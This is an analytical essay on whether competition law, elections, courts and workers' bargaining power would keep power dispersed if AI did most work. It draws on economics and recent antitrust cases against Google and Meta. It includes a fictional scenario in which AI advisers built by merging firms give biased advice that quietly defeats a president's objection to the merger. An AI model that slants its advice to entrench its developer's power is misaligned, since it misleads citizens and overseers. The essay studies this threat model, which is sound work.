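# Whether existing legal and institutional safeguards against centralisation would survive transformative AI

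## What are the existing safeguards, and what would count as their survival?

In most countries no single person, company or office controls the economy or makes all the binding decisions. This is partly because the law lets competition authorities block mergers, courts overrule ministers and voters dismiss governments. It is also because owners need workers and rulers need taxpayers and soldiers, which gives those people bargaining power. The legal checks and this dependence both developed in economies that ran on human labour. Whether they would keep power dispersed in an economy that ran mostly on machines is an open question.

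Transformative AI is AI that changes society at least as much as the industrial revolution did, here mainly by doing most human work. The term is defined by AI's effects, whereas artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can match people at nearly all cognitive tasks. A country could have AGI for years before the effects arrived, since firms and ministries take time to reorganise. Dates for transformative AI are guesswork. *Extreme power concentration*, an article by the researcher Rose Hadshar for the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, cites a survey of AI researchers. They gave even odds that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but put the even-odds date for the automation of all occupations at 2116. A gap of 69 years between two nearly equivalent questions is a good reason not to rely on either answer. The question about safeguards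 doesn't depend on the date, because it asks what would happen to them if AI did most human work.

Centralisation means that a growing share of economic output (economic centralisation) or of binding decisions (political centralisation) comes under the control of fewer people or organisations. One kind can occur without the other. A government may easily tax and regulate a giant firm, for example, and an autocrat may rule over thousands of small businesses. Centralisation is also a matter of degree, and a country can centralise a good deal without coming close to the extreme case that Stead and Hobbs describe in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*. Borrowing from Max Weber, they define power as an actor's ability to get the outcomes it favours even when others resist. In their extreme case, AI lets a small group acquire such power, the group uses it to disempower most people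 severely, and the new order becomes so entrenched that nobody can contest or reverse it.

### How dispersed power is now

No country produces close to half of world output, whether measured at market exchange rates or at purchasing power parity, which adjusts for price differences between countries. Voronoi's *The $128 Trillion Global Economy* (2026), a chart of International Monetary Fund (IMF) forecasts, uses market rates and gives the United States $32.64 trillion of a world total of about $128 trillion in 2026, or 25.5%, and China $21.55 trillion, or just under 17%. The IMF's *Statistical Appendix* (2026) puts China at 19.6% of world output in 2025 and the United States at 14.6% at purchasing power parity. Market rates are the better guide to what a country can buy abroad, and purchasing power parity to how much it produces at home.

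Companies are far smaller. 80,000 Hours identifies Walmart as the largest by revenue, with $680 billion, or roughly 0.6% of a $110 trillion world economy. These figures are a little old, and the comparison overstates Walmart's share, because revenue includes what a company pays its suppliers while gross domestic product (GDP) counts only the value each firm adds. World output had reached $118.2 trillion by 2025, according to the IMF's *World Economic Outlook* (2026), so even by this measure a company would have needed nearly $1.2 trillion in revenue to make up 1% of it.

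But a company with a small share of output can have a very large share of something everyone else needs. Stead and Hobbs report that Nvidia's chips made up 83% of the AI chip market by value in the first quarter of 2026, and that Amazon, Microsoft and Google together control over two-thirds of the world's AI computing capacity. If AI comes to do most work, those shares may matter more than Walmart's.

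Political power is less dispersed than economic power, and the trend is poor. *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026), the V-Dem Institute's yearly survey, counts 1.6 billion people in electoral democracies at the end of 2025. Another 0.6 billion live in liberal democracies, which hold proper elections and also have working checks on the executive. Together that is 2.2 billion people, or 26% of humanity; the other 6 billion live in autocracies. The number in electoral democracies jumped in 2025 only because the United States dropped from the liberal category to the electoral one. The world's average democracy score, weighted by the size of each country's economy, has fallen by over 36% since its peak in 2000, and AI had little to do with the decline.

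### Formal safeguards

A formal safeguard is a legal rule or institution that limits power. Seven of them do most of the work:

- Competition law prevents one firm from buying up its rivals or shutting them out of a market.
- Taxation and transfers prevent income from piling up with whoever owns the most profitable assets.
- The separation of powers prevents the person who commands the army and police from also writing the laws and the budget.
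- Courts prevent officials and rich private parties from ignoring the law when it gets in their way.
- Federalism prevents a national government from deciding everything, since states or provinces keep their own legislatures, taxes and police.
- Elections prevent rulers from staying in office once a majority wants them out.
- A free press prevents the powerful from hiding what they do from the people who might stop them.

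The safeguards depend on each other. Voters can't punish abuses that the press hasn't reported, and a court that rules against a president needs a legislature that won't abolish it. The safeguards can also conflict, because a state strong enough to restrain a company is itself a concentration of power. 80,000 Hours argues that closer government oversight of AI firms would make it harder for a company to seize power but might make it easier for officials to do so.

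### Practical dependence

People have to enforce laws, and rulers and owners who could ignore them often have a practical reason not to, because they need many people's work, taxes or obedience. This practical dependence gives those people leverage whether or not the law protects them.

Suppose a port earns $1 million a day and can't move a container without its dockers. Each day of a strike costs the owners $1 million, so they gain by conceding anything that costs less than the strike days it prevents. If machines can replace the dockers for an extra $20,000 a day, the strike is still legal and the union still has its members, but each day of it costs the owners at most $20,000. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Hadshar described labour as a good that nobody can seize, because a government may lock a worker up but can't confiscate the ability to work in the way it can confiscate land. Automation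 leaves workers with that ability but lowers its price.

Soldiers' ability to refuse orders is a similar safeguard. A president who wants to close parliament by force has to pass the order down through generals and officers to the troops, and any of them can refuse, stall or tell a journalist. Large projects also need this kind of assent. 80,000 Hours points out that the Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak and that Amazon needs about 1.5 million. Anyone who depends on that many people has to persuade them that the project is at least tolerable, which would no longer be necessary if machines carried out the orders instead.

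Withholding cooperation restrains rulers only when many people do it at once, and often they don't. 80,000 Hours lists successful coups by tiny forces, including one in Dahomey (now Benin) in 1967 that took 60 troops. Such coups can succeed because the rest of the army is intimidated, confused or slow to respond. Rulers who depend on people also have a practical reason not to abuse them, but some do so anyway. The Khmer Rouge needed labour as much as any government does, and still murdered a quarter of all Cambodians between 1975 and 1979.

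Formal safeguards depend at many points on people's ability to cooperate or refuse. A court order takes effect because clerks, bailiffs and police officers carry it out, and a defeated president leaves because the officials and soldiers he would need to stay in power refuse to help him. Stead and Hobbs call the loss of this leverage across work, markets, armies and administration "human redundancy". They class it as a way for concentrated power to entrench itself, more than as a way to acquire power. That seems right for the extreme case. In milder cases, the loss could come earlier and weaken a safeguard even if its text stays the same.

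### Abolition, loss of effect, survival

A safeguard has three possible outcomes. A government can abolish it, for example by repealing a merger statute or cancelling an election. It can stay on paper but lose its effect, or it can survive and keep working.

Abolition is easy to spot, but a safeguard that has lost its effect is harder to detect because the law reads the same as when it worked. A usable test, which follows from Weber's definition of power, is whether the safeguard can still change a decision that the strongest party wants, over that party's resistance. A lack of interventions does not show whether a safeguard works. If a competition authority blocks no mergers for five years, it may be ineffective, or companies may have stopped proposing mergers that they know it would block. The informative cases are those in which a powerful party pushed for something and someone else tried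 to stop it.

80,000 Hours uses a fictional scenario to illustrate how safeguards can lose their effect. In 2029 an American company, Apex AI, builds a system that does AI research as well as human scientists. Its competitors, some of them Chinese, are only months behind, so the US government pools all American AI development in "Project Fortress", under a classified council of officials and laboratory executives. Apex gets three of the nine seats and supplies the council's security systems, data analysis and AI advisers. By 2032 AI companies generate most federal tax revenue. The president then proposes to block a merger between Apex and another developer, Paradox AI, which would give one company 60% of the computing power for American AI. The council's economic models predict that blocking the merger would cause economic collapse and let China overtake. Citizens who ask their own AI advisers,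 mostly weaker versions of Apex or Paradox systems, hear that the merger serves the national interest, and the president's proposal "dies quietly".

Nobody repeals any safeguards in this scenario. The president still has the authority to object, and does. But the merging companies built every remaining source of advice, and the tax base now depends on them. By 2035 the executives could seize the council outright, but don't, because its decisions already favour them.

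The scenario is weak evidence, and 80,000 Hours presents it as a stylised illustration of one of many possible outcomes. It depends on many assumptions, above all that nobody with access to a decent rival model notices the bias in the council's advice. It also leaves out the state attorneys general and private plaintiffs, who can sue to stop a merger under American law whether or not the president objects. The scenario is useful because it shows how ordinary the failure could look from outside.

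Elections can fail in the same way. Hadshar described a second scenario to 80,000 Hours, in which Americans still vote but biased AI systems run by large technology companies help the parties choose candidates. Nobody has a job, so the candidate who promises the best handouts wins, while a small group decides foreign policy and investment elsewhere. In principle, this would not meet V-Dem's definition of electoral democracy, which requires elected officials to hold power in fact as well as in name, but someone would have to notice that they no longer held it.

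Partial versions of this outcome have already occurred without transformative AI. Nord and colleagues find that the score for legislative constraints on the American executive fell by a third in 2025, to its lowest level in over 100 years, while the electoral parts of American democracy held steady. Congress still sits and still has its powers. Worldwide, the number of liberal democracies fell from 45 in 2009 to 31 in 2025 while the number of electoral democracies rose from 46 to 56, so checks on the executive have been eroding in countries that still hold real elections. These scores rest on the judgement of country experts, and one year of American data is limited evidence. But they do suggest that some of a country's safeguards can fail while others survive, so each needs its own test.

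### Dispersal has costs too

The argument for concentrating power that wins in the Apex council has some merit. If one developer had no competitors, it would feel no pressure to skimp on safety work to stay ahead. If only a few organisations held the most dangerous systems, fewer people could use them to make a biological weapon. And if one country held all the power, war between great powers would stop being a risk. 80,000 Hours presents these arguments but replies that regulation, international agreements and technical work could reduce the same dangers without a monopoly. It adds that the struggle to become the monopolist might make everyone more reckless. It remains undecided on whether concentration would, on balance, help or hurt with the other risks from AI.

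The danger of a struggle for control is a strong argument against extreme centralisation, because the benefits arrive only after somebody has won. It is a weaker argument against moderate centralisation, such as a licensing rule that leaves five companies with the most dangerous models where there might have been fifty, because nobody has to conquer anyone to bring that about. Safeguards can therefore survive some centralisation, provided that people outside the controlling group keep the ability to refuse, and to undo the arrangement if it goes wrong.

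Survival raises two questions: whether the safeguards hold inside a country once AI does most of the work, and whether keeping them puts that country at a disadvantage abroad. In 2019 Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI risk, argued that AI would favour very large organisations and that countries which resisted centralisation might grow more slowly and lose their say over the long-run future. If he is right, a country could keep its safeguards at home and still lose influence abroad. The two questions also affect each other. In the Apex story, the objection to the merger fails largely because people fear China, and that fear sways them whether or not blocking the merger would have lost the country its lead.

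## Why might advanced AI push companies and governments towards centralisation?

Wei Dai's prediction that AI would favour very large organisations depends on what stops organisations from growing today. The economist Ronald Coase gave the standard account in *The Nature of the Firm* (1937). A company that needs something done can buy it on the market or organise it internally. Buying involves costs on top of the price, because the company has to find suppliers, compare their charges and negotiate a contract for every job. It can avoid most of these costs by hiring an employee, who signs one contract and agrees to follow instructions within certain limits.

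Coase argued that one company does not produce everything because hiring does not always save money. Each extra task tends to cost more to organise than the one before. Managers of a growing company make more mistakes about where its people and machines would be most useful, and costs rise faster if the tasks are far apart or very different from each other. A company therefore grows until organising one more task inside costs as much as buying it on the market or leaving it to another company.

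Suppose each task bought on the market carries $10 of search and contracting costs, and organising the nth task internally costs n times 10 cents. The hundredth task costs $10 to organise internally, so the company stops at 100 tasks. If the internal cost falls to n times 5 cents, the company grows to 200 tasks, and at n times 1 cent it grows to 1,000. The best size is m/c, where m is the market cost per task and c is the amount by which the internal cost rises with each task. Real costs won't rise in a straight line, but as long as they rise with each task, cheaper internal coordination makes the best size larger.

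### Why large organisations become inefficient

Some of the internal cost comes from people wanting different things. Economists call this the principal–agent problem. An owner (the principal) hires a manager (the agent) who has his own aims and knows things the owner doesn't. A division head may hide that a product is failing because cancelling it would shrink his budget. Headquarters then pays auditors to check on him, and he spends part of his week preparing for them.

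Even loyal employees lose information as they pass it up to headquarters. If each of six layers of management passed on 90% of what headquarters needed to know, only 53% would arrive. Headquarters would then make poor decisions even if everyone below it were honest and hard-working.

### Wei Dai's argument

*AGI will drastically increase economies of scale* (Wei Dai, 2019) begins with the advantages large companies already have. They can spread fixed costs over more output, and some services become more useful as more people join them. Mergers between monopolies in different industries can also remove waste. Suppose steel costs $50 a tonne to make and a monopolist charges $80. A carmaker that would gain $65 from another tonne doesn't buy it, so the economy misses a $15 gain. If the two companies merge, the steel division can supply the tonne at cost.

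Coordination costs among humans, as Dai put it, rise faster than the number of people involved, which limits how far companies can grow to collect these gains. He then imagined a company staffed entirely by AGIs, each trying to do what the chief executive wants. A copy that knows a product is failing has no budget to protect, so it reports the failure when another copy asks. The company no longer needs most of its auditing, internal bargaining and bonus schemes, so it can grow much larger before reaching Coase's limit. On grounds of output alone, Dai saw no reason why copies of one AGI shouldn't run the whole economy. This would work even if the copies were no cleverer than people, as long as they shared an aim, which human employees rarely do.

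Finally, Dai thought some countries would foresee all this, nationalise their productive resources and place them under one AGI that answers to a leader or a small group. Other countries would then be under pressure to copy them to avoid falling behind. He thought this pressure would also affect competition policy. Rivalry between countries now gives governments a reason to restrain monopolies, because monopolies tend to make an economy less efficient. If giant AI-run companies made the economy more efficient, the same rivalry would give governments a reason to let them grow.

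Rohin Shah, an AI alignment researcher who debated the post with Dai, doubted that rivalry between countries explains most limits on company size. He thought voters' fear of concentrated power mattered more, and Dai agreed that this fear would persist in some countries. Dai also recalled that many people in the West supported central planning when the Soviet economy seemed likely to overtake theirs. He considered this a cautionary tale about predicting the future from theory, including his own. It is also evidence that expecting faster growth can build support for centralisation, whether or not the growth arrives.

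In *What fully automated firms will look like*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel imagines Google replacing its 30,000 middle managers with copies of an AI version of its chief executive, Sundar Pichai. The copies would review every piece of code and answer every customer, then pass what they had learned back to a central system. Patel gives himself only a 25% chance of being roughly right. He also notes that the principal–agent problem would move upwards, because the AI management would know everything about the company while the shareholders would know no more than they do now. Such a company could have millions of small shareholders and still be controlled by whoever instructs the AI.

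### What remains once everyone shares an aim

Shah found the argument compelling for AGIs that do what their operators intend, but he doubted that shared aims would solve everything. When he worked at large companies, he agreed with the company's goals but still couldn't easily understand its plan, because it was too large and complex. Explaining such a plan to perfectly loyal workers could be just as hard.

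How much companies would grow depends on the size of this leftover cost. In the example above, internal costs rise by 10 cents with each task. If 8 of those cents come from conflicting aims and 2 from communication, AI that removes the conflict lets the company grow from 100 tasks to 500. If 2 come from conflicting aims and 8 from communication, it grows only to 125. The company grows in both cases, as Dai concludes, but his further conclusion that companies would grow enormously doesn't necessarily follow.

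Dai replied that a company could avoid most communication costs by running each division as if it were a separate firm, an arrangement he took from the economist Robin Hanson. The chief executive would step in only where coordination brought a clear gain, such as making divisions charge each other efficient prices. Shah objected that the divisions would no longer compete with outside firms, so their survival wouldn't show which ones were good. Separate profit-and-loss accounts would help, as Dai pointed out, but less if each division had become the only producer of its kind. By the end Shah was more convinced that principal–agent problems outweigh the other costs. Dai still had some doubt, because Hanson had written that "even perfect value matching is consistent with quite poor coordination" and hadn't told him what else was needed.

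The argument also assumes a single general AI system, whereas the researcher Eric Drexler thinks a collection of specialised services is more likely. Shah pointed out that services trained for different tasks would probably have principal–agent problems with each other. Dai agreed, but saw this as a reason for companies to switch to a single AGI. Imperfect alignment would also bring back some of the old problems. It might even make them worse, because every copy would share the same fault and there would be no honest colleague to report it.

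### Hayek and local knowledge

Loyal workers are of limited use if the centre doesn't know what to tell them. Friedrich Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, argued that it can't know, because the knowledge an economy runs on exists only as scattered and often contradictory fragments in many people's heads. Someone might know, for example, that a ship is about to sail half empty, that a machine is sometimes idle or that surplus stock could fill a gap in supply. Much of this can't usefully be reported to a planner, because statistics lump together items that differ in place and quality, and a decision may depend on those differences. Hayek concluded that planners must leave such decisions to the "man on the spot".

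That person still needs to know something about the rest of the economy, but he can learn it from prices, so nobody has to collect all the facts in one place. If a tin mine closes, for example, the price of tin rises, and thousands of manufacturers use less of it or switch to substitutes, although hardly any of them know about the mine.

Hayek was replying to economists such as Oskar Lange and Abba Lerner, who argued that a planning board with enough information could run an economy efficiently. For decades the evidence favoured Hayek's side. But his argument relies on limits to how much local knowledge people can write down and send, and to how much of it one decision-maker can absorb, and these limits could change.

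### How AI might weaken Hayek's case

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, argue that AI loosens the limits on how much knowledge a central decision-maker can gather and process. Machines can digitise paper records, learn unwritten skills from transcripts and sensor data, and find patterns that no person would notice. They can also process far more information at once than people can. Even in the 1980s, without modern AI, the cookie chain Mrs. Fields used a central computer system to tell each shop when to mix dough, which varieties to bake and when to hand out free samples. "The manager's responsibility is to execute the plan – not to plan," said Debbi Fields, the company's co-founder.

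Their model has a headquarters and two local managers, who could each be running a café. Whoever owns a café decides how to use it. Each party first makes an effort that no contract can specify, such as learning what the neighbourhood likes to eat, and they divide the proceeds afterwards. The split depends on what each party would add to every possible partnership, a rule known as the Shapley value. A manager who owns her café could earn something even if talks with headquarters broke down, so she keeps more of the reward for her effort and puts in more effort. If headquarters owns both cafés, she loses that fallback, but headquarters can coordinate the two.

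Two numbers determine which arrangement is better. The coordination multiplier, λ, measures how much more the manager's effort is worth when headquarters directs both cafés together. Local autonomy, α, is the share of that effort's value (with headquarters and her own café only) that she could realise alone. If v is the value of a little more effort with headquarters and one café, the parts of her reward that differ between the two arrangements are:

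- λv/6 if headquarters owns the cafés
- v/6 + αv/2 if she owns her own

Central ownership gives the manager a stronger incentive when λ is greater than 1 + 3α, where λ is the factor by which coordination multiplies the value of her effort and α is the share of the value she could realise alone. If she could realise a fifth of the value alone, λ has to be more than 1.6, and if she could realise half, it has to be more than 2.5. Because central ownership also gives headquarters an incentive at least as strong as before, meeting this condition is enough to make centralisation more productive, though centralisation is sometimes more productive even when the condition isn't met.

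In the model, Hayek's case is the one where the manager's knowledge can't be transferred. Headquarters then gains nothing by owning her ovens, because they are useless to it without her, and taking them only weakens her motivation, so local ownership is always better. Once AI can copy her knowledge, headquarters can own both the ovens and the knowledge, and the condition on λ applies again. Transferable knowledge therefore makes centralisation possible without guaranteeing it. In workshop slides for the same chapter, Hitzig and Brynjolfsson (2025) similarly find that the best owner of transferable knowledge depends on whose effort adds more.

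Brynjolfsson and Hitzig then let headquarters handle only K of N cafés at a time. If the cafés are alike, the condition becomes λ > (N/K)(1 + α(N+1)/(N−1)). With 100 cafés and an α of 0.2, coordination has to multiply the value of effort by about 12 if headquarters can handle 10 cafés, which is hardly plausible. The required multiple falls to about 2.4 if headquarters can handle 50 cafés, and to about 1.2 if it can handle all 100. A large increase in processing power could therefore make centralisation the better choice even if nothing about the cafés changed.

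In the model, the main drawback of centralisation is that managers who own nothing make less effort. This fits well with Dai's argument, because AI managers that shared the chief executive's aims would work equally hard whoever owned the assets. The AI copies Dai describes would remove this incentive problem and better data would reduce the knowledge problem, so a company with both would face fewer limits than either argument alone suggests.

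Brynjolfsson and Hitzig list forces that work against centralisation. AI may do badly in rare situations with little data, and a local system can react faster than a distant one when milliseconds matter. Laws may require human decisions or block mergers. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect the technical limits to affect a shrinking share of the economy, which is reasonable if AI can do most human work. They also concede that knowledge can spread from the centre outwards. A corner shop that could rent a national chain's forecasting systems might no longer need to join a chain.

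A more serious weakness is that managers in the model can cooperate only through headquarters, not by making deals with each other. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig point out that a central hub needs only one link to each manager, or 100 links for 100 managers, whereas direct dealing needs 9,900. That is a good reason to prefer a hub when each link takes up human time. But if software can negotiate thousands of contracts overnight, direct dealing becomes practical too.

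### AI also makes markets cheaper

*The Coasean Singularity?* (Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, 2025) starts from the costs that the model omits, which are those of learning prices, negotiating terms, writing contracts and checking compliance. AI agents could do all of this for very little. An agent can ask a hundred suppliers for quotes at once, then monitor the chosen supplier for months. Shahidi and colleagues expect this to change which tasks companies buy and which they do themselves, though they don't claim that companies will shrink. Under Coase's rule, companies would shrink if only the cost of buying fell. In the numerical example, cutting the market cost from $10 to $1 reduces the company from 100 tasks to 10.

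AI would presumably cut both internal and market costs. If both fall by 90%, the company stays at 100 tasks. If the internal cost falls by 90% and the market cost by half, it grows to 500 tasks. If the internal cost falls by half and the market cost by 90%, it shrinks to 20. So Dai's argument holds only if internal costs fall by a larger proportion than market costs.

Advanced AI might lead companies to do more work in-house, because copies of an AI working for one owner don't have the conflicting interests of a buyer's agent and a seller's agent. However cheaply those agents negotiate, they still seek different prices, and each has a reason to hide what it knows. Shahidi and colleagues also warn of new frictions in markets full of agents, including congestion, deliberately confusing prices and attempts to manipulate an agent's decision rules. But they expect agents to make it much cheaper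 to verify identities and enforce commitments, which would make outsiders easier to trust and so weaken one reason companies now bring work in-house. The balance probably differs between industries, because it is easier to write a contract for standard parts than for a research project whose goals change every week.

Small companies also wouldn't guarantee dispersed control. Training a foundation model, the large general-purpose system on which AI agents run, has high fixed costs. If agent providers need their own models, Shahidi and colleagues expect them to become about as concentrated as model developers already are. An economy could then have millions of small firms that all rent AI agents for purchasing, legal work and accounting from a handful of suppliers. Each firm would be independent in Coase's sense, but the suppliers could raise prices or withdraw the service.

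### Can a planner learn what prices reveal?

In *Liberalism Forever* (2026), the philosopher Simon Goldstein and the law professor Peter Salib defend Hayek on different grounds. They accept that AI will get better at combining existing information, but doubt that it can replace the way markets draw information out of people. Someone who can't say how much she values a shorter commute still reveals it when she chooses between two flats at different rents. On a stronger version of the view, which they also take from Hayek, her valuation doesn't exist until she faces the choice, so no amount of data collection could find it beforehand.

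This is a good objection to a planner who assigns people their flats. It is weaker against a single company that owns all the flats, because the company could post rents, watch what people choose and adjust. Walmart already learns about its customers this way. A sole seller would still learn less than competing sellers, since its customers can't show that they would have preferred a rival's product, and nobody outside the company can try an idea that its managers have rejected. Patel, drawing on the essayist Gwern Branwen, similarly argues that internal planning in fully automated firms can be more efficient for a while, but drifts away from reality unless profits and losses correct it from outside. Ten giant competing companies would still get that correction, but one AI running the whole economy would not. Dai's argument is therefore more convincing as a case that companies would grow much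 larger than as a case that one company would run the whole economy.

Goldstein and Salib also question whether a planner would have any advantage over a market. Under the first welfare theorem, a standard result in economics, a perfectly competitive market leaves no way to make one person better off without making someone else worse off. Even a superintelligent planner couldn't improve on that. At best, it could reach a comparable result with lower running costs, but AI would lower the market's running costs too.

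The theorem assumes there are no monopolies, but Dai's merger of steelmaker and carmaker is attractive because both are already monopolies. Goldstein and Salib recognise this and treat market failure as the crucial question. They think democratic governments can deal with it, as when the United States broke up Standard Oil. If they are right that markets and planners would perform roughly equally well, Dai's pressure to centralise mostly disappears. But there would be no pressure to decentralise either, so control would depend on who already owned the scarce inputs and what the law allowed them to buy.

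### Company size so far

Companies have been getting larger, at least in the United States. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig report that the four biggest retailers' share of sales rose from under 15% in the 1970s to over 40% by 2025. Across the American private sector, the four largest companies' average share of their industry has risen by 5 to 8 percentage points since the late 1990s. They also cite research in which heavy investment in information technology is associated with larger companies, and large software investments precede gains in market share.

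Most of this happened before companies could use anything like today's AI. It is evidence that earlier information technology helped large organisations more than small ones, but AI may not have the same effect. The retail figures also overstate how much choice shoppers have lost. Most of the rise since 1990 came from chains expanding into new areas, and a chain that opens in a town can raise national concentration while giving that town one more shop. More recently, the ten largest American companies made up about 38% of stock market value, double their share in 2010, but this reflects the profits investors expect as well as the size of the businesses.

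In September 2025, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig offered mainly anecdotes as direct evidence on AI. In one, Anthropic let a language model make the main decisions for a small shop, which failed to make a profit. They also count AI-based start-ups as a sign of centralisation and quote a co-founder of one, Gamma, whose growth manager built his own analytics system instead of asking a data team. That could equally be an example of decentralisation, since an employee far from the top gained an ability that used to belong to a specialist department. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig listed the obvious test, whether companies that adopt AI then centralise their decisions, as a subject for future research.

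Studies that attempt this test will need to choose their measure of size carefully. Research on information technology found that companies that invested heavily in it grew mostly in sales and much less in headcount. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, expects AI to produce billion-dollar companies with a single employee. Such a company would be tiny if measured by employment, but its owner would control a great deal of output and depend on almost nobody else's work to produce it.

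## Can competition law keep AI companies from gaining too much power?

Strikes do little to restrain a company that produces a great deal with almost no staff, so that task falls mostly to the law. Competition law, which Americans call antitrust, lets authorities block mergers that would substantially reduce competition and act against a dominant company that abuses its position, for instance by refusing to sell one product to customers unless they also buy another. A company that breaks the law can be ordered to change its behaviour or sell part of its business. American authorities usually have to persuade a court first, whereas the European Commission can make the decision itself, and the company can then appeal.

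Having a monopoly is legal. In *United States v. Grinnell* (1966), the US Supreme Court limited the offence of monopolisation to wilfully acquiring or keeping monopoly power, and excluded growth that comes from "a superior product, business acumen, or historic accident". European law likewise allows a company to hold a dominant position but forbids abusing it.

Most of the growth that Wei Dai predicted would be legal under these rules. If copies of one AI could run steelworks, hospitals and law firms better than the present owners do, the company that controlled the AI could build each business from scratch and win customers on price, leaving the authorities no mergers to review. MediaPost's *Google Pushes Court To Scuttle Search Monopoly Verdict* (2026) reports that Google defended its search business in similar terms on appeal: "Competition on the merits never violates the antitrust laws."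 Google lost at trial because it had also paid phone makers and browser companies to make its search engine the default. Most very large companies probably do something similar, so the gap in the law may be smaller in practice.

Competition law also covers only some kinds of power. American courts judge harm mainly by prices, output, quality and innovation. A company that charged little and kept improving its products could gain a lot of influence over a government without giving anyone grounds for an antitrust suit.

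### Standard Oil

Goldstein and Salib are more hopeful, partly because the United States broke up Standard Oil in 1911. They also point out that neither Standard Oil nor U.S. Steel dominates world markets today, despite their enormous early leads. The owner of a scarce resource has no monopoly on ideas for using it, and hoarding it raises prices, which encourages other people to invent substitutes.

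The break-up of Standard Oil shows that a safeguard can change a decision even when the strongest party resists. John D. Rockefeller's company fought the case to the Supreme Court, lost, and was split into 34 companies. But the process was slow. In 1892 Ohio's supreme court ordered the state's Standard Oil company to leave Rockefeller's trust, and his lawyers responded by regrouping the businesses under a New Jersey holding company. The federal government sued in November 1906 and won its final victory in May 1911. By then Standard's share of American refining had already fallen from a peak of about 90% to under two-thirds, as new oilfields in Texas and elsewhere brought in competitors. This history supports Goldstein and Salib's point about markets better than their point about break-ups.

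The break-up of Standard Oil did not reduce its owners' wealth. Each shareholder received a proportional stake in the successor companies, their shares rose steeply, and Rockefeller became richer. Until enough shares had changed hands, the same people owned companies that were supposed to compete with each other. Breaking up an AI company would similarly spread control over prices and investment, but spreading the wealth would require another measure, such as a tax.

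An AI developer would be easier to split than an oil company in one respect, because a court could give every successor a copy of the same model. But the court would have to divide the chips and researchers among them, and each successor might then be too small to train the next model. The time a case takes is a bigger problem for the analogy. The Standard Oil suit lasted four and a half years, which was tolerable because refineries did much the same job in 1911 as in 1906. By contrast, OpenAI released ChatGPT two years after the government sued Google over search, and nearly two years before the judge ruled that Google had broken the law.

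### The cases against Google and Meta

Competition cases now take about as long in court as they did in Rockefeller's day, but judges have become more reluctant to break companies up. The last big American success was the break-up of the telephone company AT&T, which the company agreed to in 1982.

| Case | Suit filed | Outcome | Time taken | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard Oil | November 1906 | May 1911 | 4 years 6 months | Break-up into 34 companies |
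| AT&T | November 1974 | January 1982 | 7 years 2 months | Break-up by settlement, completed in 1984 |
| Google (search) | October 2020 | September 2025 | 4 years 10 months | Duties to share data and results |
| Meta | December 2020 | November 2025 | 4 years 11 months | Government lost |
| Google (advertising technology) | January 2023 | September 2026 | 3 years 7 months | Rules on conduct |

The dates for the three recent cases are when the trial judges ruled, so the cases themselves will last longer. *DC Circ. Tees Up Google, Meta Cases For January Arguments* (Perlman, 2026) reports that the appeals court will hear the Google search and Meta cases in January 2027.

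In the search case, Judge Amit Mehta declined to make Google sell its Chrome browser. He instead ordered it to give rival search engines some of its data and supply them with search results. ABC Money's *Google defeats DOJ bid to force ad tech sale* (2026) reports that shares in Google's parent company, Alphabet, rose 9% in a day after the ruling, adding about $234 billion to its value. Investors had evidently taken the threat of a harsher remedy seriously. Nearly a year after Mehta's final order, the data-sharing and search-result remedies still weren't ready, and he told a hearing that the delays worried him (Koenig, 2026, *Google Search Judge 'Increasingly Concerned' By Fix Delays*).

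Google can also keep sharing advertising revenue with Apple and others, which the enforcers want the appeals court to stop, according to MediaPost's *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court* (2026). State governments go further and want to ban Google from paying to be the default search engine on phones. Without a ban, they say, Google can buy its future position with "the fruits of yesterday's anticompetitive conduct" (Dreid, *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default*, 2026). The same problem would arise if an AI company had used illegal contracts to finance its early research, because a court could cancel the contracts but the company would keep the models it had developed with the money.

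The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) went to court to make Meta sell Instagram and WhatsApp, which it had bought in 2012 and 2014, but the judge ruled that the FTC had failed to prove that Meta held a monopoly. In its reply to the FTC's appeal, Meta argues that competition from TikTok and YouTube leaves it with no monopoly today (Koenig, 2026, *Meta Tells DC Circ. To Reject FTC Appeal*). If the judge was right, the case further supports Goldstein and Salib's argument, because a new competitor limited Meta's power when the authorities couldn't. It also shows how late the law can act, since the court ruled more than a decade after the purchases, based on the market at the time of the ruling. The ruling would have come just as late if Meta's lead had grown.

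The advertising case is the clearest test of break-ups because the court had already found that Google broke the law. In April 2025 Judge Leonie Brinkema ruled that it held two illegal monopolies, one in the software websites use to manage their advertising space and the other in auctioning that space, through its AdX exchange. Google had tied the two products together. The Justice Department asked her to make Google sell AdX, which charges websites 20% of each sale, but she refused in September 2026. The Straits Times' *Google escapes ad tech breakup in third Big Tech antitrust loss* describes this as the third failed American attempt in a row to break up a large technology company.

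Judge Brinkema's reasons for not ordering Google to sell AdX would matter in a case against an AI developer. A break-up requires a "significant causal connection" between the illegal conduct and the monopoly, a standard from the 2001 Microsoft case. National Law Review's *Court Declines to Order AdX Divestiture in Google Ad Tech Case* explains that the government didn't show one, since AdX also owed its position to lawful advantages such as demand from Google's own advertisers. An AI developer whose lead came mostly from better research could make the same argument, even after a court had found that it broke competition law in other ways. Brinkema also wrote that "lack of trust alone" can't justify a forced sale, according to National Law Review's *Google Keeps AdX as Court Orders Behavioral Remedies in Ad-Tech Antitrust Case*. Nobody had identified a credible buyer for AdX, either. If an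 AI developer worth hundreds of billions of dollars were put up for sale, the obvious buyers might be other giant companies.

The rules she ordered instead are quite strict. Google has to stop tying the two products together, let rival software receive bids from AdX on equal terms, and give a monitor access to its source code for six years. An expert witness for the government estimated that removing one of Google's pricing rules would by itself cut the 20% fee to about 16.6%, leaving websites another $34,000 per $1 million of advertising. The US Department of Justice claimed victory in *Department of Justice Again Wins Substantial Relief Against Google* (2026).

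Websites will have to wait for the money, though. In October, Google and the government were still arguing over details, including who nominates the monitor, according to AdExchanger's *Google And The DOJ Filed Their Proposed Final Judgments*. The order takes effect 60 days after the judge signs it. If she signed at the end of 2026, Google would have to connect AdX to a widely used open-source bidding system by about September 2027 under the government's timetable, or March 2028 under Google's. Google also wants up to two more years to apply the remedies abroad.

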